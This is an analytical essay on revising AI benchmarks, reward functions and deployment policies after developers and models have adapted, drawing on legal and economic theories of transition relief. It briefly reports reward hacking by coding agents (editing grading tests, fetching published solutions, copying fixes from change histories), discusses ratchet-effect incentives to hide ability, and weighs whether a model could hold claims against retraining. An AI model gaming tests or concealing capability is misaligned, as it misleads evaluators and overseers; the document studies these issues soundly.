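# Revising an objective after agents have adapted to it: benchmarks, rewards and deployment policies

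## What it means to revise an objective that agents have adapted to

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which AI laboratories came to routinely report their new models' scores. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting those scores and advised other developers to stop too. Its reasons, given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), were that flawed tests rejected correct solutions and that the models had seen some of the answers in training.

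Something similar can happen wherever one party sets a standard and others organise themselves around it. An *objective* is whatever scores a population, rewards it or determines what it may do, such as a benchmark, the reward in a training run, or the terms on which a company lets people use a model. A population has *adapted* to an objective once its members act differently because of the objective, for instance by choosing other training data or by building a product around a feature. A *revision* is a change to the objective after that adaptation has begun. The timing matters because changing a test that nobody has prepared for causes little trouble beyond the tester's own work.

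A *stranded strategy* is a way of acting that was worthwhile under the old objective but is not under the new one. WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 office tasks such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records, provides a small example. The 2024 version required models to write each action in a set text format for the test software to parse, and failures to follow the format dominated the results. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) moved every model to the structured interface that providers now offer for calling tools, and those failures vanished. Any training a team had given a model in the old format no longer helps on that test.

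A *banked gain* is something an agent has already earned, such as a published score, a rank, a right or an income. An agent can lose the gain without losing the strategy that earned it, or the reverse. A team's 2024 score may stay on the record after the method that produced it goes out of use, or the team may lose the score to a regrade while the method remains as good as before.

### Four kinds of revision

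The simplest reason to revise an objective is that it contains a mistake. RuleArena Tax is a benchmark that tests whether models can work out a tax bill from written instructions. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that the program behind its answer key skipped an instruction to enter zero where a subtraction came out negative. In one case the key showed a refund of $387 when following the instruction gives a bill of $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. When Xiao and Cai re-marked three models' existing responses, 61 went from wrong to right. One went from right to wrong because its errors had cancelled out and matched the faulty key. Corrections can change scores by a large amount. Styles and Miller scored GPT-4 at 49% on the old WorkBench and 57% on the corrected one. Corrections are also the easiest revisions to defend,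 because the old objective's wording supports them, but they leave open whether to change the marks that agents have already received.

Closing an exploit differs from fixing other flaws in an objective, because an exploit lets an agent collect the score without the ability that the score is supposed to track. Using an exploit this way is usually called *reward hacking*. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the testing firm began in August 2026 to give zero to attempts that had earned their marks by reward hacking, for example by editing the tests that grade them or fetching a published solution. Reading a software library's documentation counts as ordinary work, and so does an unsuccessful search for the answer by an agent that then solves the task itself. Those who lose points when a maintainer closes an exploit may not have earned them through any real achievement.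 How strong their complaint is depends partly on whether they knew they were exploiting a flaw and whether the rules forbade it at the time.

A maintainer may also make a sound test harder. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, from its broader Intelligence Index because models had saturated it, meaning that their scores were too bunched near the top to distinguish them. The next month it added a hard subset of a physics test to the same index, made by removing 30 of 70 questions that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. In both cases, no earlier score was wrong and nobody had cheated. But the same model can score 90 on an easy test and 45 on a hard one, so readers need some way of knowing that the model hasn't changed.

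Changing the aim itself is the most unsettling kind of revision. The Coding Agent Index did this in October 2026, when it replaced one set of software tasks with FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change. Developers who had aimed at whatever the earlier tasks credited were meeting the objective as it then stood. No audit of the old tasks can show that they were mistaken, so the argument has to be about who may choose the new aim and on what grounds. It can be hard to distinguish a change of aim from the correction of an error. In RuleArena's airline tasks, the written rules don't specify how to allocate baggage among the possible charges, and adding an instruction to minimise the cost makes the answer definite. Xiao and Cai count that as a new task because the instruction supplies a preference that the original lacked.

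In practice, one release often combines several of these changes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) issued version 5 of the Intelligence Index on 27 October, it added two benchmarks, upgraded three, dropped three, and for the first time based most of the index on private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, now or soon) grew from 3 points to 12. Cleaning up the index's test of factual knowledge explains little of that, since models scored on average only 2 points lower on the new version. The gap was widest on a refined set of expert questions and a new set of scientific computing tasks. This could be because open-weight models are weaker at difficult work or because they had gained more from questions already in public circulation, and we can't tell which from these two gaps alone.

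### Changes that look forward and changes that reach back

A revision is *prospective* if it applies only to future results and *retroactive* if it rescores past results. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, allows only prospective revisions. Its maintainers never edit a published release. They issue corrections in a new release with its own fixed versions of the tasks, websites and code, and advise comparing results only within a single release.

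Regrading old results can change a ranking even when no score falls. τ²-bench tests agents on customer service conversations, and its maintainers announced a fix to the grading of its banking section. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, applied the new grading code to saved conversations and found that no pass became a fail. The regrade still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 submissions and lifted one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Some of the submissions it passed or tied with lost standing because another submission's score was corrected.

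Maintainers can regrade old answers if the question and its materials are unchanged, but as Xiao and Cai point out, they need new answers if the question itself is different. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has been revised in both ways. In October 2026 its maintainers corrected the key for one item on acute rheumatic fever and regraded the models' stored replies, although they could no longer measure one part of that item's results. A month earlier they had turned nine items into forced-choice questions and rerun all 25 models on them. For November's update to Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in its coding index, Artificial Analysis applied the new grading programs to saved work and kept the old score for any attempt those programs could not grade.

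A prospective revision can still reduce the value of gains already made. OpenAI didn't change any old SWE-bench Verified scores when it dropped the benchmark, but a developer who had advertised one was left with a score that the benchmark's own publisher no longer stood behind. Whether the score changed doesn't settle whether the developer had a legitimate expectation, meaning one that the rule's maker has some duty to respect.

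### Who adapts

Three populations recur, and the first is developers who compete on a benchmark. They can read an announcement, guess what the next version will reward and object if they dislike it. Many other people also rely on the developers' scores. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that by the time OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, its scores regularly appeared in sales decks, executive briefings and companies' internal adoption plans.

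The second population is the users and businesses that have built around a deployed model. The objective they adapt to is a *deployment policy*, the provider's terms on what the model will do, for whom and for how long. They adapt by writing instructions that suit one model, training staff on it, or selling a product that depends on it. Benchmarks can also influence their decisions. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director took no part in the test and may never hear that its publisher has dropped it.

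The third population is a trained model, or many of them, and it adapts through *reinforcement learning*, a method in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on what it does. A *policy*, in this field, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For a language model it is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to each possible next piece of text. The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number for what it does, such as 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Because an action may pay off only later, many methods also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total reward to come from a given situation if the agent goes on acting as it does now. For a policy $\pi$ in a situation $s$ this is

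$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where the $r$'s are the successive rewards, the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In one common family of methods, training runs in a loop. The agent acts, the reward function scores the result, and the algorithm compares the total reward $G$ with the value it had predicted. It then nudges the network's parameters in proportion to

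$$\left(G - V^{\pi}(s)\right)\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

in which the second factor is the direction that makes the chosen action $a$ more probable. If the prediction was 5 and the agent collected 8, the difference is +3 and the action becomes more likely next time. If it collected 2, the action becomes less likely. Over many rounds the policy moves towards whatever earned more than expected, whether or not that was what the designer had in mind.

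Changing the reward function does not by itself change the policy. At first, the network still favours the actions that the old reward reinforced, and its value estimates still predict the old rewards. Suppose earlier training had reduced the probability of some action to one in ten thousand, and the new reward favours that action. The agent will hardly ever try it, so the algorithm will rarely have a success to reinforce. A developer can start preparing when a maintainer announces a change, but the network's parameters change only once training under the new reward is under way. Training many policies together complicates this further, because each is also responding to others that have not yet adapted.

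### An invented example

Two teams build coding systems and run them on the same test. The maintainers then replace the test, and both teams run their unchanged systems on the new one. The teams and figures are invented.

| | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| Team B | 70 | 68 | −2 |

Team A had put 100 hours into its system, 40 of them into skills that only the old test rewards.

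Team A has lost its rank, going from 10 points ahead to 18 behind. It has also lost the use of 40 hours' work. Early notice of the change would have saved some or all of those hours, but it might not have saved the lead. The published 80 is still a true record of the old test, but it no longer means what readers take it to mean. Anyone who compares it with Team B's new 68 will conclude that Team A is 12 points ahead. This loss of meaning affects readers and customers at least as much as Team A, and it would have occurred even if both teams had dropped by 20 points and the ranking had not changed.

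Something close to this happened in June 2026, when Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 on the index and passed Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, at 73. The reversal doesn't establish that honest work overtook copied work, because Codex's low score on the dropped test, 31 against 64 to 84 on others, could have had causes other than not copying. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken, many because they rejected working solutions.

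The invented figures also don't show whether Team A's 40 hours went on tricks or on real ability. If the time went on tricks, such as learning which incomplete answers the old grading program accepted, the 80 overstated what the system could do and the 50 is probably more accurate. The team's claim to sympathy is then weak, though it has still lost the hours. If the time went on real ability, say in repairing programs written in an old language that the new test leaves out, the system is as useful as ever to a bank that runs such programs, and the 50 understates its value to the bank. Both explanations fit the same four scores, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the two tests, such as trying the system on old programs that neither test contains.

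So what Team A gained from its 40 hours does matter, but more for some questions than for others. It matters a good deal for fairness, which concerns what the maintainers owe Team A, if anything, and who had the right to decide that the old skills should stop counting. It matters less for comparability, which is whether anyone can convert an old 80 into a score on the new test. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that adding new results to an old ranking assumes the revision affects every candidate about equally. Here one team fell by 30 points and the other by 2, so no single adjustment would work for both, whatever the reason for the fall. The remaining question is how quickly Team A, or a trained network in its position, can relearn and recover from 50, and whether the 40 hours now help, hinder or make no difference.

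## What is owed to those who relied on the old rule

Whether the maintainers owe Team A anything for its 40 hours is a version of a question that lawyers and philosophers usually ask about governments. When a government changes a tax, bans a product or opens up a licensed trade, some people lose money on decisions that were sensible when they made them. The arguments about what those people can fairly demand don't transfer perfectly to AI, because a government can force people to obey its laws, while a developer can ignore a benchmark and a business can, at some cost, switch to another company's model. Benchmark maintainers and AI companies have less power over people than governments do, so they may owe them less. But most of the arguments concern planning, promises and incentives, which matter wherever one party sets the terms and others rely on them.

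### Stable rules and the claims they create

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1969) described Rex, a king who repeatedly fails to make law. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists Rex's eight mistakes, which include abusing retroactive legislation and changing the rules so often that his subjects can't guide their actions by them. Fuller thought that a ruler who makes any of these mistakes badly enough has failed to make law at all, because people can't follow such rules. He regarded most of the requirements for avoiding them as ideals that lawmakers approach by degrees, so he did not think that every change wrongs somebody. The requirements apply even to laws with mistaken or evil aims. By the same reasoning, a benchmark with an excellent aim would give developers no guidance if its maintainers changed it every fortnight.

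Fuller's word "abuse" allows for some retroactive changes, and American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. Ius & Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity* recounts that Justice Samuel Chase, in *Calder v. Bull*, distinguished *ex post facto* laws, which are mostly penal and which the Constitution forbids, from merely retroactive laws, which it permits even though they may be unwise. By that standard, regrading an old score is different from punishing a team for a method that the rules allowed when the team used it. Removing a team from a leaderboard and calling it a cheat is closer to punishment than quietly correcting its score, even if the team loses the same number of points either way.

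Fuller also thought that rulers can bind themselves by how they behave. He wrote that a government must respect "the justified expectations created by its treatment of situations" that no announced rule covers (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2021). A maintainer who has let teams search the web for two years, without ever writing the permission down, has arguably created such an expectation.

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) argues that when people do what just institutions encourage them to do, they acquire rights under the publicly recognised rules, and others have a duty to meet these *legitimate expectations*. The rights don't depend on merit. After a game, people often say that the losing side deserved to win because it showed more of the skill that the sport calls for, but the winners still have a right to the trophy under the rules.

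This distinction explains why a maintainer might leave a published ranking alone while doubting that the best system came first. It also helps when the grading contains an error. In the RuleArena tax benchmark, the answer key skipped a written instruction, which was the publicly recognised rule. On Rawls's reasoning, developers whose models followed that instruction had a claim to the marks all along, and regrading gives them those marks. Nobody had a claim to the one mark that depended on the faulty key.

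On Rawls's argument, someone who has done what the rules reward has a claim to the reward, but it doesn't follow that the rules must keep rewarding the same thing. Team A could keep its 80 and still have no right to a test that credits its old skills. Rawls was also writing about the main institutions of a just society, and it isn't obvious what would make a benchmark just.

### Expectations that the rule-maker caused

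Alexander Brown's *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations* reviews several accounts of when it is legitimate to expect a rule to continue. Jeremy Bentham tied expectations to law. Someone who buys a deer expects to keep it because the law makes it theirs, so a change in the law should apply only to later cases. Bentham also thought that the pain of losing something one counted on should weigh more than a gain the other side never expected. Allen Buchanan, reading Rawls, ties legitimacy to justice, so an expectation stops being legitimate as soon as the institutions behind it become unjust. Brown doubts that Rawls, who was describing an ideal society, meant this. For Meyer and Sanklecha (2011), legitimacy depends on the rule-maker's authority. If a legitimate government properly passes a law that limits personal carbon emissions, citizens can no longer legitimately expect to go on emitting as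 before.

Brown thinks the decisive question is whether the agency caused the expectation. The agency must be responsible for a decision that affects someone's important interests, both sides must know this, and the agency must have led the person to believe that it would act in a certain way. It may do so intentionally or negligently, as when it knows that a practice is about to end but fails to warn people in time, or leaves the warning to others and does too little to confirm it. An agency can also create an expectation inadvertently, merely by having granted a benefit in the past, but Brown thinks this supports only a procedural claim, perhaps to a hearing before the benefit stops. If the agency took reasonable steps to warn people that the rule might change, it isn't responsible for their belief that the rule would stay.

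On Brown's theory, an expectation can deserve protection even if the agency had no legal power to create it. This is closer to the position of Dutch courts, which can protect such expectations, than to that of English courts, which refuse to. Suppose a salesperson at an AI company promises a hospital five more years of access to a model without the authority to do so. If we extend Brown's theory from public bodies to companies, the missing authority would not by itself defeat the hospital's claim. The resulting duty is *prima facie*, meaning that strong enough reasons can override it. In a blog post, Brown argues that agencies should have leeway to disappoint legitimate expectations for the public good if they pay adequate compensation.

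In *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, the political theorist Fergus Green (2019) examined theories based on legitimate expectations, property, efficiency and justice, and found all four inadequate. They tend towards extremes, in which the government either protects existing holders completely or leaves them to bear every loss. Green asks how a change affects people's wellbeing and whether it treats them fairly, and considers which policy each reason supports and how strongly. The answer is often a policy that gives people the time and means to adapt. For a coal miner who loses a job to climate policy, that might mean retraining rather than a guarantee that the mine will stay open. Green's later article, *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations* (2020), rejects legitimate expectations, Brown's central concept.

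Brown and Green would probably disagree about some retired models. If a provider promised to keep a model available for five years and retires it early, it has broken an obligation under Brown's theory, even if the customer can move to a better model in an afternoon. Under Green's theory, that customer has suffered little harm that needs repair. If the provider gave clear warning but a small clinic needs six months to move, the clinic has a stronger case under Green's theory.

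### The economic case against routine protection

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like other uncertainty, which people normally manage themselves. Kaplow's *Transition Policy* (2003) compares a change in the law to a flood. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years but bear only part of the loss when it floods. Compensation for legal change is like insurance without a premium, so it encourages people to rely too heavily on rules that ought to change.

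Suppose that a company can spend 100 on a product that will earn 120 if a provider keeps a certain feature and nothing if the provider drops it, and that the chance of its being dropped is 30%. The expected earnings are 0.7 × 120 = 84, so the product isn't worth building. Now suppose that someone will refund half of any earnings the company loses. Its expected income rises to 84 + 0.3 × 60 = 102, and it builds. The company expects to gain 2 and whoever pays the refund expects to lose 18, so together they are 16 worse off than if the company had done nothing. More generally, if the product costs $K$, earns $V$ under the old rule and faces a probability $p$ of a change, and the refund covers a share $c$ of the loss, the company builds when

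$$(1-p)V + pcV > K,$$

although the product is worth building only when $(1-p)V > K$. Ordinary insurance avoids the problem if the premium reflects the risk. A fair premium for this cover would be 18, and after paying it the company would again expect to lose 16.

Kaplow also thinks that arguments from expectations are circular. People can reasonably expect compensation only if governments usually compensate losers, so their expectations can't be used to decide whether governments should. Brown can answer that the claim arises from what the agency did to produce the belief. This answer works best for specific assurances and is weaker for someone who simply assumed that a rule would last.

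Limiting protection to retroactive changes doesn't avoid the issue either. In Kaplow's example, an investment pays off evenly over thirty years. A new tax that begins after the first year is formally prospective, but it still applies to the returns from the other twenty-nine. If losers deserve compensation for bad luck, consistency also seems to require taxing the winners. Dorf on Law's *Pulling the Rug Out From Under People Is Unfair* (2015) points out that when a city repeals an old rent-control law, the gain goes to current owners who bought their buildings cheaply because of it. In the invented example, Team B rose to first place without improving its system, yet hardly anyone would suggest that it owes something for that.

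Kaplow's reasoning sometimes favours applying a new rule retroactively. If a product was always dangerous and the regulator has only just found out, liability for past harm gives manufacturers a reason to look for dangers early. If the product does harm only because it interferes with a technology invented later, liability for earlier sales would discourage production that was harmless at the time. A benchmark exploit resembles the product that was always dangerous, because the marks it earned never reflected the intended ability. Teams that expect to lose such marks have less reason to hunt for exploits. A change of aim is more like the arrival of the new technology, so the argument does not support rescoring old work under the new aim.

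The economist Gordon Tullock (1975) explained in *The Transitional Gains Trap* why people defend rules from which they no longer profit. A government programme gives a windfall to those who are in the industry when it starts. Later entrants spend money or effort to get in, until they do no better than they would elsewhere. Ending the programme would then cause them large losses. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) gives the example of the first state university in South Carolina. Its early graduates gained because degrees were scarce. Enrolment then grew until going to university paid no better than going to work, but closing the university would still have hurt whichever students were then enrolled.

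People disagree about what is fair to those caught in the trap, as taxi licences show. Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap* gives the example of Bob selling Jim a medallion, the permit that some cities require for each cab. The price includes the future profits from restricting competition, so Bob keeps the gain and Jim earns only a normal return. If the city then lifts the restriction, Jim has a valid complaint. Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated?* argues that buyers like Jim had already received a discount for that risk. An earlier analysis of New York valued a medallion's lease income at $240,000 if it were certain to last for ever, but medallions sold for $100,000. That price is consistent with buyers seeing about a 6% chance each year of losing everything.

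That is a good reason not to compensate those buyers, if fear of deregulation explains the whole discount. But buyers would also have paid less if they disliked risk, or if they could earn more elsewhere than the 5% interest rate used in the calculation. The analysis dates from 1994, so it doesn't show that people who paid between $500,000 and $1 million shortly before Uber arrived got a similar discount.

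Benchmarks can create the same trap without anyone buying a licence. The first team to specialise in a test gains a lead, which disappears once its rivals specialise too. After that, specialising only lets a team keep up, but every team would still lose from a new test. A team that protests against the change therefore wasn't necessarily profiting from the old test.

### Where the economic case is weaker

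Kaplow states the main assumptions behind this argument, which are that the new rule is an improvement and that people know in advance what relief to expect. If regulators sometimes ban useful products by mistake, the fear of such bans reduces useful production, and relief would limit the damage. Kaplow thinks the argument still holds on average, though with less force, if rule-makers are right more often than wrong.

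Compensation also affects the rule-maker's incentives. Kaplow compares a legal change to an accident that either party could have helped to prevent. A victim who is fully compensated has no reason to take care, but neither does an injurer who pays nothing, so a rule-maker who never pays for disruption may cause too much of it. Kaplow replies that governments don't collect the benefits of their reforms either, and that making them pay only the costs could lead them to reform too little. This reply is weaker for a company that retires a model. The company keeps what it saves by no longer running the model, while its customers pay to move, so it has a reason to retire models too early.

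Firms also differ in how well they can bear risk. A large corporation with many shareholders can absorb the loss of one product, but a two-person firm that depends on one model can't spread the risk and may struggle to find an insurer. Kaplow accepts that insurance markets can fail, and generally prefers requiring people to buy insurance to giving them free relief. The law article *Ex Ante/Ex Post* offers more support for rescuing people from the bad results of risky choices, on grounds of fairness as well as welfare, but concludes that most legal transitions don't present a compelling case for doing so.

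Protecting some of those who complied with the old rule can be efficient, regardless of what they expected. Shavell (2008) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* that past compliance reduces the benefit of a new rule. Suppose an old filter costs 18 and removes 90 tonnes of soot, a new one costs 20 and removes 95, and each tonne removed is worth 1. A new factory should fit the new filter, for a net benefit of 75 rather than 72. A factory that already has the old filter would spend 20 to remove only 5 more tonnes, so it should keep the old one. Similarly, if a business rewrote its product last year to suit a provider's rules, slightly better rules may not be worth a second rewrite.

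### Forms of transition relief

A rule-maker who decides to soften a change can do so in several ways, which put the cost on different people.

| Form of relief | What the rule-maker does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announces the change before it takes effect | Those who would benefit from the new rule, because they wait; those who relied still bear what they can't avoid in time |
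| Phasing in | Applies the change in steps | Those who relied and those who would benefit, in shares that depend on the schedule |
| Exemption for existing holders | Keeps the old rule for people already under it | Newcomers, who face stricter terms, and anyone the old rule harms |
| Compensation | Changes the rule at once and pays the losers | Whoever funds the payment, such as taxpayers or a company's owners and customers |
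| None | Changes the rule at once | Those who relied on it |

For a given amount of help, Kaplow prefers compensation to exemption and exemption to delay. Compensation lets the new rule take effect for everyone immediately. An exemption lets the old rule's problems continue among existing holders, and it can leave them better off than before, as when a ban on new manufacturers protects existing ones from competition. Delay may also let newcomers in under the old rule, and some will hurry to get in before it ends. But governments rarely pay compensation except when they take someone's property.

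Kaplow also thinks that applying most of a change at once is often better than applying all of it late. Suppose the marginal benefit of moving towards the new rule falls linearly to zero at the full change. Going a fraction $x$ of the way then secures $x(2-x)$ of the total benefit. Going 90% of the way immediately secures 99%, while delaying the full change for a tenth of the period secures only 90%. Either option spares those who relied on the old rule roughly a tenth of their loss. A leaderboard can apply most of a change by giving a new test 90% of the weight, but some revisions, such as retiring a model, can't be made in part.

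The best form of relief also depends on why the rule is changing. Six months' notice helps a business that has to rewrite its software, but when a maintainer plans to close an exploit, the same notice mostly gives teams more time to use it.

### Swimming's record book

When swimming's governing body, then called FINA, banned polyurethane suits, it let stand the world records they had helped swimmers set. In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, whose polyurethane panels compressed the body and reduced drag, and by the following year rivals were selling suits made entirely of polyurethane. FINA voted to restrict the suits just before the swimming events at the 2009 world championships in Rome, where swimmers set 43 world records. From 1 January 2010 it allowed only textile suits, which could run from waist to knee for men and from shoulder to knee for women.

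The manufacturers had about five months' notice, and FINA did not exempt suits it had already approved from the new rule. The swimmers kept their records, which fits Rawls's view because they had worn what the rules allowed. Deleting only the records that depended on the suits would also have required FINA to guess how fast each swimmer would have been without one.

Later swimmers were at a disadvantage because they had to beat the old times without the same equipment. Paul Biedermann's 400 metres freestyle record of 3:40.07, set in Rome, stood until April 2025, when Lukas Märtens beat it by 0.11 seconds. The suit may not explain all of those sixteen years, because an exceptional swim can also stand for a long time. FINA could instead have closed the old list of records and opened another for textile suits, which would have let Biedermann keep his record and given later swimmers one they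 could chase on equal terms.

### Tests for a revision

Six questions follow from these arguments. The answers don't add up to a score, because the writers disagree about what some of them show.

1. *Was the change foreseeable?* For Kaplow, people who could see a change coming should have allowed for it when they invested, and the price they paid may already reflect it. Brown would still protect someone to whom the rule-maker had given a specific assurance. On Green's approach, foresight matters mainly because it may have given people a chance to adapt.

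2. *Did the rule-maker give notice?* Fuller and Brown both have reason to want it, and Brown would ask whether the warning came in time and whether the rule-maker left it to others. Kaplow counts the cost to those who have to wait for a better rule.

3. *Does the change reach back?* Bentham would apply new rules only to later cases, and Fuller objects to the abuse of retroactive law. Kaplow would sometimes reach back on purpose, when the harm was there from the start.

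4. *Was the reliance reasonable and honest?* A team that knowingly exploits a grading flaw isn't doing what the benchmark encourages, so Rawls's argument gives it little help. The hard cases involve practices that a maintainer tolerated without writing a rule. Fuller and Brown can recognise an expectation there, while a view that ties expectations strictly to formal rules can't. Kaplow would ask only whether the investment was worth making given the risk of a change.

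5. *Who decided, and what did they stand to gain?* Meyer and Sanklecha give a legitimate authority wide freedom to end an expectation, whereas Brown can hold even an agency that exceeded its powers to what it led people to believe. Kaplow's accident comparison draws attention to whether the rule-maker bears any of the cost. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, competed on it and then advised others to abandon it. That doesn't make its reasons wrong, but it gives outsiders cause to check them.

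6. *Could the people affected object beforehand?* Brown allows for expectations about procedure, which can include a chance to be heard. Kaplow warns that deciding on relief case by case invites costly lobbying, and a few people with large losses often organise better than many with small gains. Tullock's trap adds that existing holders may fight a good reform even if they earn nothing special from the old rule. These are reasons to answer objections on their merits without giving the objectors a veto.

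### Who can hold a claim

Brown's theory covers businesses, groups and institutions as well as individual citizens, so a firm can have a legitimate expectation, but this doesn't settle how much the firm's loss matters. Kaplow sees little need to protect a large company from risk when its owners have spread their investments. Green gives wellbeing weight of its own, which directs attention to the firm's workers and customers.

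Users can have strong claims because they often have no say in a change and hear of it late. But their claim may be against someone other than the rule-maker. Brown requires both sides to know that the decision affects the person's important interests. A benchmark's maintainers have never heard of Ganhotra's engineering director, so the director's complaint would more naturally be against the vendor who presented the score as a reason to buy.

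Whether a trained model can have a claim is much less certain. A language model can produce predictions about how its developer will treat it, and the developer may have caused those predictions through training or through public promises about the models it retires. If the model also has interests, so that its treatment can be good or bad for it, it's hard to see why it should have no claim merely because it isn't human. Brown already extends expectations to organisations, which have no feelings. Opponents can reply that organisations' claims matter because of the people in them, and that prediction alone isn't enough. The value function in reinforcement learning predicts rewards, but Brown's theory also requires a belief that the other party *should* act in a certain way. A model may produce sentences that express such a belief because its training data contain many similar sentences by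 people. Retraining with a new reward may also remove the very preference that the change would have frustrated, leaving the model with no complaint. Defenders of model claims can answer that we wouldn't excuse a wrong to a person just because the wrongdoer had also altered the person's preferences. But that answer assumes that the model had interests, which can't be established from theories of legal change.

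## How expected revision changes behaviour in advance

People often respond to an expected rule change before it happens. A developer who thinks a benchmark will last only another month won't spend half a year preparing for it, and a business that expects a provider to drop a feature may never build on it. A rule-maker who ignores these expectations will therefore misjudge what people do.

### Promises that are best to make and then best to break

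A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it is the best one to announce but not the best one to keep once others have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the example of patents in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A government that promises patents encourages people to invent. But once an invention exists, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to break its promise, and people who foresee this won't invent.

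A threat can fail because people expect it to be withdrawn. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but any houses built there would be worth protecting with expensive dams. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people who understand its position will build houses anyway, because they know that it will then protect them.

To put this formally, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the rules in two periods, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each, and $S$ a measure of welfare that everyone accepts. People choose $x_1$ partly because of the $q_2$ they expect. Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for the way their choices depend on the rules and on earlier choices. A rule-maker who waits until the second period takes $x_1$ as given and picks the $q_2$ for which

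$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial q_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial q_2}=0.$$

The best plan from the start adds another term to the left-hand side:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial q_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

This is the value of what people did earlier because they expected $q_2$. By the second period they have already made that choice, so the rule-maker has no reason to count its value.

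The rule-maker in this argument shares the public's aims and considers the whole future at every step. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. According to Kydland and Prescott, it also arises even if people can only partly predict what the rule-maker will do.

An AI company faces the patent problem when it promises to keep a model available for five years. The promise persuades businesses to build on the model, but once they have, the company may do better by moving its computers to a newer one. Benchmark maintainers can face the flood-plain problem. They might warn that they will remove the score of any model trained on leaked questions. If nearly every developer trains on them anyway, removing the scores would nearly empty the leaderboard, so the maintainers may prefer to replace the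 test. Developers who expect that have little reason to heed the warning.

### The ratchet effect

Agents also have a reason to hold back when they expect good performance today to raise their next target. Bhaskar (2014) traces this problem to discussions of Soviet planning, in which a factory that met its target got a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes basing future targets partly on current performance as an almost universal feature of economic planning.

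Suppose that a factory earns a bonus $b$ for each unit it produces above its target. It produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ in two periods, with targets $T_1$ and $T_2$, and it values a payment next period at a fraction $d$ of the same payment now. The planner raises the target by a share $k$ of any excess, so that $T_2 = T_1 + k(y_1 - T_1)$. The factory's total bonus is worth

$$b(y_1-T_1)+d\,b(y_2-T_2).$$

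An extra unit now earns $b$ immediately but raises the next target by $k$, which costs $dbk$ in today's terms. The unit is therefore worth

$$b(1-dk).$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $k = 1$, the incentive is only a tenth of the bonus. With $k = 0.5$, it is as high as 55% because the example stops after two periods. If the same rule runs indefinitely, part of the increase carries over into every later target, and the unit is worth $b(1-d)/(1-d+dk)$, or about 18% of the bonus.

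This calculation assumes that the factory knows how the planner will revise the target. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who doesn't commit to a revision rule in advance and doesn't know how productive the factory is. These invented figures follow their model. Producing $y$ units costs a weak factory $y^2/2$ and a strong one $y^2/4$. The planner pays 1 per unit and charges a fixed fee, which it sets at 0.5 in the first year so that even a weak factory breaks even. In the second year, it raises the fee to 1 for a factory it knows to be strong, which takes all of that factory's profit.

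| Strong factory's first-year output | First-year profit | Second-year fee | Second-year profit | Total, with $d = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, its most profitable output | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, the same as a weak factory | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A strong factory does better by hiding its strength, at least if the planner takes low output as proof of weakness. If every strong factory hides, the planner can't tell from low output whether a factory is weak. The planner then offers a smaller bonus in the second year, which makes hiding less profitable. Depending on the figures, all, some or none of the strong factories hide.

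The planner may respond by raising the first-year bonus, so that a factory gives up more by holding back. It may even set terms so harsh that a weak factory closes, because a strong one could then hide its ability only by producing nothing. Laffont and Tirole (1988) argue that considering only two levels of ability understates how much hiding to expect.

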